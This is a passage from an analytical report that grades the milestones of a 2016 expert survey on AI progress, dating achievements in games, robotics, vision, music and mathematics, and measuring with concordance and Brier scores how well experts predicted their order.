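The grouping milestone requires a program to sort pictures into classes after training on labelled pictures of completely different classes. Alexander dates it to 2021 without naming a system. But in 2020, Kai Han and colleagues at Oxford trained a program on 882 of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Given unlabelled pictures from 30 other categories, the program put about 82% of them in the right group, while random grouping would have scored a few per cent. Since the milestone has no pass mark, 2020 seems the better date under both rules.

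Recognising an object after one labelled picture is harder to grade. The survey's example is a system that, after seeing one image of a platypus, can recognise platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person can. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, image programs often needed hundreds of examples of each object. In 2022 Shell Xu Hu and colleagues reported about 95% accuracy from one labelled example per category, but their program only had to choose among five categories and had already seen unlabelled pictures of all five.

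PerSAM, a 2023 system, comes closer to meeting the milestone. It takes one marked photograph of a particular backpack or pet and finds the same one in other scenes. The object is new to the system, so only the comparison with people is untested. The milestone therefore gets a lenient date of 2023, and the strict grade remains open.

The video milestone requires a system to take a short clip, build a 3D model of the scene, and produce a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle. Both graders counted this as done, and Alexander dates it to 2021. Most such work at the time used neural radiance fields, which researchers at Berkeley and Google introduced in 2020. In this technique, a small neural network learns the colour and density of each point in space until the pictures it produces match the real ones. It can then produce pictures of the scene from new camera positions.

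Early versions needed dozens of photographs of a scene in which nothing moved. By 2021 researchers could work from one ordinary video, but the results looked good only near the original camera path. The survey's example is a walk through a house along "a very different path" from the one filmed, so 2021 counts only on a lenient reading. Newer systems guess at surfaces the camera never saw. Their results can look realistic but may not match the real scene. Because the survey's wording requires a video of the same scene, it is still undecided whether AI has met the milestone on a strict reading.

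### Poker

The case for dating the poker milestone to 2019 rests on Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em, the game used in the World Series of Poker main event, with six players at the table. Earlier programs had beaten professionals one against one, but game theory guarantees a strategy that won't lose on average only in the two-player game.

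Pluribus first played against copies of itself for eight days on a single server, which gave it a rough strategy for the whole game. During a real hand, it searched a few moves ahead, taking into account that each opponent might switch between several styles of play. Brown and Sandholm estimated that the training would cost about $150 in rented computing.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of about $5 a hand, with a larger compulsory bet of $100. Even after a correction that removed much of the luck, its winnings were only about two standard errors above zero, which is good but not overwhelming evidence that it was the stronger player. In a second test, two professionals, including Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker main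 event in 2000, each played alone against five copies of Pluribus and lost on average.

The World Series is a set of tournaments, though, and Pluribus did not play in one. In its tests, every player began each hand with the same number of chips. In a tournament, stacks become very unequal, the compulsory bets keep rising, and a player who runs out of chips is usually eliminated. A program that handled only equal stacks would need more work before it could enter.

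But the milestone requires only play that is good enough to win, which is a lower standard than it sounds because luck matters so much in a single tournament. Chris Moneymaker, an accountant who had qualified online, won the main event in 2003. Adjusting to tournament play also seems easier than what Pluribus had already done, because players with few chips have fewer sensible options. Alexander's three judges all accepted Pluribus. The date is therefore 2019 under both rules, close to the predicted year of 2020, although anyone who requires actual tournament play would leave the strict grade open.

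### StarCraft, Atari and Go

DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to the StarCraft milestone in the same year. It beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz five games to none, but he then won a live game against a version that had to move the camera around the map as a person does. By October 2019, a later version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official European server.

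AlphaStar did not reach the milestone under either rule. The milestone is about the best players, and although AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked players, the top professionals were rated well above it. It also received lists of units and their positions from the game software instead of watching the screen, which only the lenient rule would allow.

In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard Atari test. It learned each game from the screen and the score, with no game-specific knowledge. Neither Levermore nor Alexander counted the all-Atari milestone as reached. In the survey's notes, though, "games" means the researchers' test set, as in the statement that an earlier program beat professional testers on 47% of games. Respondents probably read the milestone the same way, although a literal reading would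 include the several hundred games for Atari's console. On the test-set reading, the date is 2020 under both rules, five years before the predicted year.

The other Atari milestone requires a program to beat human novices on half of the games after 20 minutes of play. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which matched or beat the human reference score on about half of 26 games after two hours of play. It learned to predict the result of each move, so it could practise partly on its own predictions and needed less real play.

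Dropping the time limit would put the milestone before the survey, since the earlier program would probably have beaten novices on most games after hundreds of hours of practice. Allowing two hours instead of 20 minutes is a much smaller concession. The 26 games were also easier than average, but EfficientZero was compared with scores set by a practised tester rather than a novice, and these two differences may roughly cancel out. The lenient date is 2021, with more doubt than most, and the strict grade is open.

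The Go milestone has a similar condition. The machine must beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimates that number at about 50,000 for Lee Sedol, the champion whom DeepMind's AlphaGo beat in 2016. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. KataGo, a program that David Wu designed to learn efficiently, became stronger than any person after about four million games, which is far fewer than AlphaGo played but still about 80 times Lee's total. Because the training limit is central to the task, the milestone remains open under both rules.

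### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down two-dimensional towers of blocks. Respondents expected machines to beat the best human players by 2019, earlier than any other milestone. In 2023, according to Alexander, this was the only milestone still unmet after the date by which respondents had given it a 90% chance.

Researchers have run a contest for this task, AIBIRDS, since 2012. Each program uses the screen image to choose its shots and has a limited time to score as many points as it can on levels that are new to it. The organisers have also matched the best programs against conference attendees. People were still ahead when the two graders checked in 2023, and attendees are presumably easier to beat than the world's best players.

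The contest mostly attracts small university teams. One of the most successful, from Bamberg, built its program partly as a student project. DeepMind, by contrast, trained each of its AlphaStar agents for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. No Angry Birds project has had resources on that scale, though a large lab could use a free imitation of the game to generate as many practice levels as it wanted.

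The milestone may therefore have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it, but it is still open under both rules. The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence of what the technology allows for this milestone than for any of the other sixteen discussed here.

### An unfamiliar game

Another milestone requires a system to play a randomly chosen computer game, "including difficult ones", about as well as a human novice after playing it for less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games beforehand.

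The closest current test is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on completing levels and on how many moves the system needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores badly.

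People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best AI model at launch scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one version of the software connecting it to the games and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For the higher score, ARC Prize used features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its record of what had happened so far.

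ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing models. The higher score matters more for dating a milestone, because the survey asked what a leading lab could build, and a lab can use its own tools. The main restriction is that those tools shouldn't contain solutions to particular games, and help with managing a long record of moves doesn't violate it.

The larger problem is that the ARC-AGI-3 games all share one simple format, while a randomly chosen computer game might be a flight simulator or a fast three-dimensional shooter. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also turn-based, so a model can think for several minutes before acting, whereas a novice playing a shooter has to react in a fraction of a second. If the narrow range counts as one unmet condition, the lenient date is 2026, two years ahead of the prediction. The strict grade is still open, and settling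 it would require testing a model on games drawn at random from a large catalogue of ordinary ones.

Respondents also predicted when a machine would be able to explain its moves in any game it can play well, in a way that feels "concise and complete to a layman". Levermore accepted that AI had reached this milestone, and Alexander dated it to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

In 2022, ChatGPT could write a clear paragraph about a chess move, but it played chess badly and sometimes suggested illegal moves, so its explanation of a stronger program's move could easily have been wrong. The milestone concerns how the explanation feels, so 2022 is a reasonable lenient date. A strict pass would seem to require testing explanations across many games and checking that they give the actual reasons for the machine's moves.

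### Laundry and LEGO

A machine reaches the laundry milestone when it can fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Respondents expected this by 2022. That year, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere described SpeedFolding, a two-armed robot that folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average and succeeded 93% of the time. This fell short of the milestone, because a shop assistant folds a T-shirt much faster and fails less often.

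Companies have since made most of the claims. In April 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics said its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of a person's speed. In November 2025 another start-up, Physical Intelligence, said its robot had folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home it had not seen before. This test was much closer to the variety in a clothing shop, but the company did not compare the robot's folding with a shop employee's.

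The most impressive figures so far are from the French start-up Gobano Robotics. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reported that Gobano claimed a 99.5% success rate over an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The robot took white towels from a heap, folded them and corrected many of its own mistakes, working at 68% of a human worker's rate. This falls short of the milestone, which requires human speed and covers the other things a shop sells, such as shirts and trousers, as well as towels.

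Demonstrations that outsiders could watch have been less impressive. At the CES trade show in January 2026, visitors saw LG's household robot CLOiD fold a basket of white towels "slowly but surely", according to Hunker's *Laundry-Folding Robot Steals The Spotlight With Groundbreaking CES Debut* (2026). Gadget Flow's *Should you spend $7999 for a folding laundry robot?* reports that journalists there found its folds a bit sloppy.

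The robot in that title, Weave's Isaac 0, folds shirts, trousers and sweaters but takes 30 to 90 minutes per load and has trouble with inside-out clothes. When it gets stuck, a Weave employee can control it remotely for five or ten seconds, so its results depend partly on human help. Another home robot, Neo, does laundry while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Popular Science, so a video of it folding is little evidence of what AI can do.

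The roboticist Wai-keung Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, judged that no robot could yet reliably do the whole laundry, from sorting to ironing, and that folding alone, the only part the milestone covers, was still a challenge. He noted that picking up one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest of it, so the robot has to keep working out what it is holding.

None of these robots has met the strict standard. Gobano's robot is slow, which the lenient rule allows, but it also handles only towels. The robots that can handle clothes either need help or haven't been compared with people. The milestone is therefore open under both rules, though it could have a lenient date of 2026 if towels alone count as laundry.

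The LEGO milestone is further off, because it requires a robot to assemble any set from its instructions "using non-specialized robotics hardware". According to the survey's note, the state of the art in 2016 was joining single large pieces. By 2025, a team at Carnegie Mellon had two robot arms building small models together, but the arms used tools made specially for gripping bricks and followed a planned sequence of steps rather than a printed booklet. A large LEGO set has thousands of pieces, many of them tiny or flexible. These robots don't meet the hardware requirement or the requirement to handle any set, so the milestone remains open under both rules.

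### The five-kilometre race

The race milestone requires a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. This looked a long way off in April 2025, when more than 20 robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing, in a fenced-off lane beside 12,000 human runners, and only six finished. Lau (2025), in *Chinese robots ran against humans in the world’s first humanoid half-marathon*, reports that the winner, Tiangong Ultra, finished in two hours and 40 minutes after three battery changes, with a helper running alongside ready to catch it.

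A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57:20. The Chinese phone company Honor built Lightning with legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Lightning navigated the course autonomously. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19, but a person was steering it, and the rules added 20% to the times of remote-controlled robots.

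The milestone is about five kilometres, so the table converts each time to an average over that distance.

| Run | Time | Average per 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest robot, Beijing half-marathon, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| Winning robot, Beijing half-marathon, 2026 | 50:26 | 11:57 |
| Third autonomous robot, same race | 53:01 | 12:34 |
| Human half-marathon record | 57:20 | 13:35 |
| Human road record for 5 km | 12:49 | 12:49 |

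Lightning therefore ran more than four times the required distance, at a pace that would beat the human five-kilometre record by nearly a minute. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) says that Lightning hit a barricade near the end and fell, and that people helped it up. Other accounts say this happened to the runner-up. The disagreement makes little difference to the date, because the third robot's pace was also faster than that of the human five-kilometre record.

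At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a newer Tiangong Ultra ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record. The best robot time a year earlier was 6 minutes 34 seconds, according to *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Some experts were less impressed by the running robots. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst quoted in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), called the record-breakers "barely humanoid". Their designers had removed hands, wrists and several joints to save weight, and the robots could not stop without crashing. Alan Fern of Oregon State University told the New York Times that the half-marathon reflected Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance.

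Fern may well be right, but the milestone doesn't specify where the speed should come from. It requires only "a bipedal robot body" and doesn't mention hands, batteries or stopping. The human record-holders were not in the race, and the robots had their own lane, but the timed distance seems enough. The date is 2026 under both rules, two years earlier than predicted.

The 4×100-metre relay at the same games shows how narrow this ability is. The runners had to pass a baton, and the winning team took 4 minutes 11 seconds, according to Global Times. Four runs at the speed of the fastest robot in the individual sprint would take about 35 seconds.

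### Songs and novels

The grades for the three creative milestones are the least settled, because two of the milestones measure quality by commercial success, in the US Top 40 or on the *New York Times* best-seller list. Sales depend heavily on fame and marketing, so a machine could write a song good enough to be a hit that nobody hears, or a mediocre one that sells because people are curious about the machine.

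AI-made songs entered some charts in 2025. In November, "Walk My Walk", by an apparently AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads with only about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads. A stronger case is Xania Monet, a singer whom the poet Telisha Jones created with the music generator Suno. One of her songs reached number 30 on a Billboard chart of adult R&B radio play, so radio stations chose to broadcast it repeatedly. However, Jones wrote the words, and the milestone requires the system to compose the song.

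Listeners often can't tell such music from music made by people. In a survey that the streaming company Deezer published the same month, 97% of 9,000 people failed to identify which tracks were machine-made. Sounding human is a much lower standard than being a hit, since most songs by people never come near the Top 40. The survey and the radio play together support a lenient date of 2025. Neither chart is the Top 40, and a strict pass would require a song written entirely by a machine to reach the Top 40 or win over people who pick hits for a living.

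The other song milestone does not depend on sales. It requires AI to produce a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In April 2023, "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd, spread widely online before streaming services removed it. A person had written and performed the song, using AI only to imitate the voices.

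By 2024 Suno and its rival Udio could produce a complete song from a short description. In June that year the large record companies sued both, alleging that Suno could produce vocals indistinguishable from those of Michael Jackson and Bruce Springsteen, among others. The record companies had an interest in stressing the likeness, but they also know these voices well. On a lenient reading, AI reached this milestone in 2024. There is still no blind test by experienced listeners, and the threat of lawsuits gives AI companies a good reason not to run one.

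AI has not got this far with novels. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to about 450 words. Expert readers preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passages when the researchers had trained a model on the author's own books.

This is strong evidence that a machine can write a good page, but a best-selling novel has to hold readers' interest for several hundred pages. A short story would also count, but single stories hardly ever reach the list. The milestone remains open under both rules until a machine-written book sells well, or at least until readers in a test choose one over current best-sellers. Respondents did not expect it until 2049.

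### Predicted and actual years

The table lists the seventeen milestones by predicted year, with "open" used as before.

| Milestone | Predicted year | Strict | Lenient | System behind the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Open | Open | None |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 | Pluribus |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Open | Open | None |
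| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from screen video | 2022 | Open | Open | None |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | Open | 2021 | EfficientZero |
| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2023 | 2020 | 2020 | Han and colleagues' program |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Open | Open | None |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | 2020 | Agent57 |
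| Recognise an object after one labelled picture | 2025 | Open | 2023 | PerSAM |
| Explain its own game moves to a layman | 2026 | Open | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2027 | Open | 2024 | Suno and Udio |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Open | 2025 | Suno |
| Re-create a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Open | 2021 | Neural radiance fields |
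| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km | 2028 | 2026 | 2026 | Lightning |
| Play a random game at novice level within 10 minutes | 2028 | Open | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Beat the best Go players with human-sized training | 2034 | Open | Open | None |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Open | Open | None |

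## How closely did the predicted order match the actual order?

By late 2026, AI had reached 23 of the 32 milestones on the lenient grades and eight on the strict ones. The order that respondents gave in 2016 was somewhat better than a random one. For two milestones whose actual order is known, the combined estimates put them in the correct order about 63% of the time on the lenient grades and 57% on the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

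### Comparing orders when many tasks are unreached

Researchers usually compare two orders with a rank correlation, which requires a position for every item in both lists. Milestones that AI hasn't reached don't have an exact position in the actual order yet. For example, laundry will come after poker, which AI has already reached, but nobody knows whether it will come before or after LEGO, which AI hasn't reached either.

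Leaving out the unreached milestones would hide some of the worst mistakes, such as expecting AI to do laundry by 2022. Making up dates for those milestones would be no better, because the result would depend partly on the made-up dates.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they often use concordance to deal with it. Concordance looks at milestones two at a time and counts a pair only if it is clear which came first. If one has fallen and the other hasn't, the order is settled, whenever the second one falls. Two unreached milestones don't count, and neither do two that fell in the same year. The formula is

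$$C=\frac{R+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{R+W+T}$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs that respondents put in the right order, $W$ is the number they put in the wrong order, and $T$ is the number for which they gave both milestones the same date. A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0.5 on average, and an exactly reversed order scores 0.

Concordance ignores how far off the dates were. If every task had taken twice as long as predicted, the score would still be 1.

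### The position in February 2023

Levermore judged that ten milestones had been reached and 22 had not. The table compares each reached milestone with every unreached one, for a total of 10 × 22 = 220 pairs, using the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing. Levermore did not publish a concordance, so the concordances here are this report's own calculations.

| Reached by February 2023 | Years to a 50% chance | Right | Wrong | Tied |
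|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting long lists | 5 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Factoid questions | 5 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Six milestones at ten years (total) | 10 | 24 | 54 | 54 |
| All ten | | 105 | 57 | 58 |

The concordance is therefore (105 + 29) / 220, or 0.61.

Almost all the wrongly ordered pairs involve the six milestones that respondents expected to take ten years: transcribing speech, writing Python code, re-creating a filmed scene, explaining game moves, answering open-ended questions and answering questions with no definite answer. AI reached each of these before nine tasks that respondents had expected sooner, including laundry, StarCraft and telephone banking. The other three wrongly ordered pairs all involve Angry Birds.

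Four tasks also account for 40 of the 105 correct pairs: the newly discovered language, the best-seller, the Putnam, and publishable theorems. Respondents put all four 20 or more years away, and none had been achieved by February 2023, so each forms a correct pair with all ten reached milestones. Without these tasks, the concordance drops to (65 + 29) / 180, or 0.52, which is hardly better than chance.

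Judging by these medians, respondents could distinguish near milestones from distant ones, but not much more than that. They correctly predicted that a machine would answer trivia questions before it proved publishable theorems, but most people could probably have predicted that too.

The combined estimates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* match the actual order better. With the same grades, their concordance is 0.68, or 0.61 without the four distant tasks. Most of the improvement comes from the large group of tasks tied at ten years. Of the 54 tied pairs in that group, the combined estimates put 37 in the right order and 16 in the wrong order, and leave one tied. The fixed-years respondents therefore seem to have known something about which of these tasks were easier.

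With only ten milestones reached, luck can change the score a lot. By a standard approximation, about 15% of random orders would score 0.61 or more, and about 5% would score 0.68 or more. The true percentages are probably higher, because the approximation treats the tasks as independent. The three kinds of question answering were reached at about the same time, so a single system could raise or lower the respondents' score substantially.

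### Levermore's Brier scores

Levermore used a different measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of milestones, $f_i$ is the forecast probability for a milestone, and $o_i$ is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% for every milestone scores 0.25.

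The survey doesn't directly give a probability for his cut-off of 5.5 years, so he rounded down. For translation, respondents gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven, so he counted their forecast as 10%. He used 10% as the minimum. He acknowledged that the rounding is somewhat unfair to the forecasts, since a curve through the translation answers would give about 35%.

The forecasts scored 0.21. To see how much this score depended on matching dates to the right milestones, he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, and the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would move fastest.

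That inference seems too generous, even with the word "slight". After the rounding, 24 of the 32 forecasts are 10%, seven are 50% and one (poker) is 90%. Each forecast of 50% adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the milestone was reached. The score therefore depends mostly on how many of the reached milestones had a forecast of 10%, because each of those adds 0.81. There were six, and they make up about 70% of the total penalty. The same six account for most of the loss in concordance.

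There are few enough distinct forecasts to work out the result of every shuffle instead of trying one. The average is 0.27, and about one shuffle in six is as bad as the one he tried. About 11% of shuffles do at least as well as the experts. The experts' advantage over a typical shuffle is therefore roughly 0.05, half their advantage over his single shuffle.

A forecaster with no idea of the order could also have done nearly as well. Levermore estimated that respondents expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be reached by the cut-off. Someone who knew only that number and gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Most of the experts' success on this measure seems to come from expecting about the right number of milestones to be reached, rather than from predicting which ones.

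The Brier score can also change when the predicted order doesn't, so it is a reasonable test of the dates but a poor test of the order. He reports that the score would have been worse if every prediction had been 1.5 times longer, which would have made every predicted date later without changing the order.

He called the grades somewhat subjective. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), he counted StarCraft as reached and explaining game moves as unreached, but he later reversed both. The change raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21 and lowered the concordance from 0.68 to 0.61. The median forecast was five years for StarCraft and ten for explaining moves, so the swap moved a success from the early part of the list to the middle.

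His own reading of the period also fits poorly with his inference. He thought AI had moved faster than predicted in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. If so, the respondents' errors followed a pattern by area, roughly as one would expect if they did not know which areas would move fastest.

### Do the disagreements between graders matter?

Alexander counted the same ten milestones as reached, plus the history essay. Respondents had put the essay at seven years, earlier than the six reached milestones they had put at ten years but later than laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds. Counting the essay barely changes the concordance, which rises from 0.61 to 0.63 on the fixed-probabilities medians and falls from 0.68 to 0.67 on the combined estimates.

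They agree on the other ten milestones, but they may both be wrong about sorting. Both counted it as reached, though it probably has the least well-supported date among the language and coding milestones. If sorting alone moves to the unreached group, the concordance on Levermore's grades falls from 0.61 to 0.56, a bigger effect than that of the disagreement about the essay.

Under the lenient grades from the two preceding sections, 13 milestones had been met by the end of 2022: the same ten, the essay and the two Atari tasks. The concordance is then 0.65 with the fixed-probabilities medians and 0.71 with the combined estimates. Across the three sets of grades for early 2023, the concordance ranges from 0.61 to 0.71, and the choice of forecast affects it about as much as the choice of grader.

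Alexander was much more impressed by the predictions than these figures suggest he should have been. He counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six that they had expected too late, and concluded that they had no consistent bias. That suggests their dates were about right on average, but it doesn't show that they got the order right. If they had predicted every milestone too late by the same amount, they could have had the order exactly right. Errors in opposite directions can make tasks change places, as when the Python milestone came five years earlier than predicted and the laundry milestone didn't come at all.

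### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 there are enough dates to compare reached milestones with each other as well as with unreached ones. The table gives the concordance for both comparisons. The first figure in each cell uses the fixed-probabilities medians, and the second uses the combined estimates.

| Grades | Milestones reached | Reached against unreached | All comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
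| February 2023 (10 reached) | 10 | 0.61 / 0.68 | No dates given |
| June 2023 (the same ten and the essay) | 11 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.66 |
| Late 2026, strict | 8 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Late 2026, lenient | 23 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.63 |

The predicted order has become much worse at separating reached milestones from unreached ones since 2023. Under lenient grading, the score is now slightly below 0.5, which is not meaningfully different from chance. Looser grading can't explain the fall, because the same lenient rule gave 0.65 and 0.71 for the end of 2022.

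Mathematics is the first of two main reasons the predicted order matches the actual order less well than it did in February 2023. At that time, the Putnam and publishable-theorem milestones were unreached, as respondents expected, which gave them 20 correct pairs. Both have since been reached under the lenient grades, so each now forms a wrong pair with all nine milestones that are still unreached. Respondents were right in 2023 mostly because they separated the milestones that would come soon from those that would come much later, and that separation now holds only partly.

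The other reason is that most of the early tasks that were open in 2023 are still open. Of the nine milestones that fail both rules, respondents expected five by 2024: Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft, telephone banking and LEGO. As AI achieves other tasks, the number of wrong pairs involving these five grows.

The last column is higher because respondents did quite well at ordering the tasks that AI has reached. For the 23 such tasks under the lenient grades, the combined estimates have a concordance of 0.80. As predicted, poker, grouping and Atari came before translation, song imitation and the foot race. Leaving out the two mathematics tasks, which are last in both lists, only lowers the concordance to 0.77.

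The experts had a good sense of the order in which AI would reach the 23 dated milestones, but much less sense of which tasks would remain unreached in 2026. A correlation calculated only from the dated milestones would therefore overstate how well they predicted the order, because it leaves out the unreached tasks.

The all-pairs figure of 0.63 seems the fairest single summary because it uses every pair whose order is known, while a comparison at one date depends on the choice of cut-off. About 3% of random orders would score as well, though the earlier caveat about independence applies here too. Six of the lenient dates come from ChatGPT alone, or five plus shared credit for a sixth if one counts the search systems separately.

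The strict figure of 0.57 is harder to interpret, since many of the 24 milestones left open under the strict rule are open only because nobody has run the right test. For example, the strict grade places transcription after the 2026 foot race, although Whisper may well have met the standard in 2022. Such mistakes probably make the respondents' predictions look less accurate than they were. The lenient grades are the better guide to the order of events, even though they involve judgement calls.

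Neither set of grades fully accounts for tasks that are feasible but that nobody has done, which may include Angry Birds. Leaving out Angry Birds raises the lenient figure from 0.63 to 0.67. Also leaving out StarCraft, because AlphaStar came close in 2019, raises it to 0.70. The same reasoning doesn't apply to laundry, since several companies are trying hard to build a robot that can fold it.

### The largest inversions

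An inversion is a pair of milestones that were reached in the opposite order to the one predicted. One way to measure its size is the number of years respondents expected between the two. By that measure, every inversion of more than 12 years involves the Putnam or publishable theorems.

The table compares the five most overdue milestones with four that were reached before them. Each figure in the last four columns shows how many years later respondents expected the task at the top than the task on the left, according to the combined estimates.

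| Still open | Predicted year | Years late so far | Publishable theorems | Putnam | Five-kilometre race | History essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 7 | 40 | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| Laundry | 2022 | 4 | 38 | 28 | 6 | 4 |
| StarCraft | 2022 | 4 | 37 | 28 | 6 | 4 |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | 2 | 35 | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| LEGO | 2024 | 2 | 35 | 25 | 3 | 1 |

AI reached the theorem milestone 33 years earlier than predicted on the lenient grades, the Putnam 25 years earlier, the race two years earlier and the essay three or four years earlier.

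All the inversions in the theorem column depend on the lenient grade. Under the strict rule the theorem milestone is also open, so the order of the tasks is unknown. Even the lenient date is provisional. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. If the date stands, the survey's respondents were not alone in expecting the milestone later. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the tests of mathematics and coding that he discusses, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

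The inversions in the other three columns hold under both gradings. The widest, at 31 years, is between the Putnam and Angry Birds, but it is also the most open to the objection that no large lab has tried Angry Birds. The 28-year inversion between the Putnam and laundry is better evidence that respondents misjudged difficulty. They expected a machine to fold clothes as well as a shop assistant a generation before one could match the best young mathematicians, but so far machines have only matched the mathematicians.

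The Putnam also came before the foot race, although respondents had expected the race 22 years sooner. This reversal also holds under both gradings, but narrowly. AxiomProver's proofs came about four months before Lightning's half-marathon, and the reversal disappears under the strict grading if the six-hour limit counts as part of the competition.

The combined estimates contain 58 inversions that appear under both gradings. Angry Birds, laundry and StarCraft account for 22 of them. Most are much smaller than the mathematical ones, and some are too small to take seriously. For instance, respondents put telephone banking only 1.4 years before the essay, which is well within the noise of a few dozen answers. The four-year gap between laundry and the essay is harder to dismiss, because respondents put laundry first in both framings.

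## Are occupations becoming automatable in the order predicted?

AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. None is fully automatable yet, so there is no actual order to compare with the predicted one, but partial progress gives some evidence. Respondents in 2016 put AI researcher last, more than 30 years after the other three. Anthropic now says its Claude models lead about a quarter of its AI research and development, while robots have yet to carry out a complete operation on a patient without a surgeon.

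### The forecasts

In the surveys, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. As with the milestones, only feasibility counts, so an occupation can qualify even if employers haven't replaced their workers.

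*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* breaks down the 2016 answers by the region where respondents were undergraduates. The table shows the median number of years from 2016.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |

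Across all respondents, the predicted dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. The order was the same in Europe and North America, but Asian respondents gave almost the same date for truck drivers and retail salespeople.

The most distant forecasts are very rough. Asian respondents expected machines to be able to do every job within 104 years, but to be able to do AI research only five years after that, which is inconsistent because AI research is a job. Only 97 people answered the 2016 question about all jobs, so each region's medians probably come from a few dozen people at most.

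In one way, though, the predicted order of the jobs is better evidence of what researchers thought than the order of the milestones, because the same people dated all four jobs, while a different random group dated each milestone. The questionnaire listed surgeon before retail salesperson, so respondents weren't simply giving later dates as they went down the list.

In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the predicted automation dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI researchers were still last in 2023, after surgeons, but retail salespeople seem to have replaced truck drivers as the first of the four. In the 2024 survey, the predicted date for all occupations moved earlier again, from 2116 to 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak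 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

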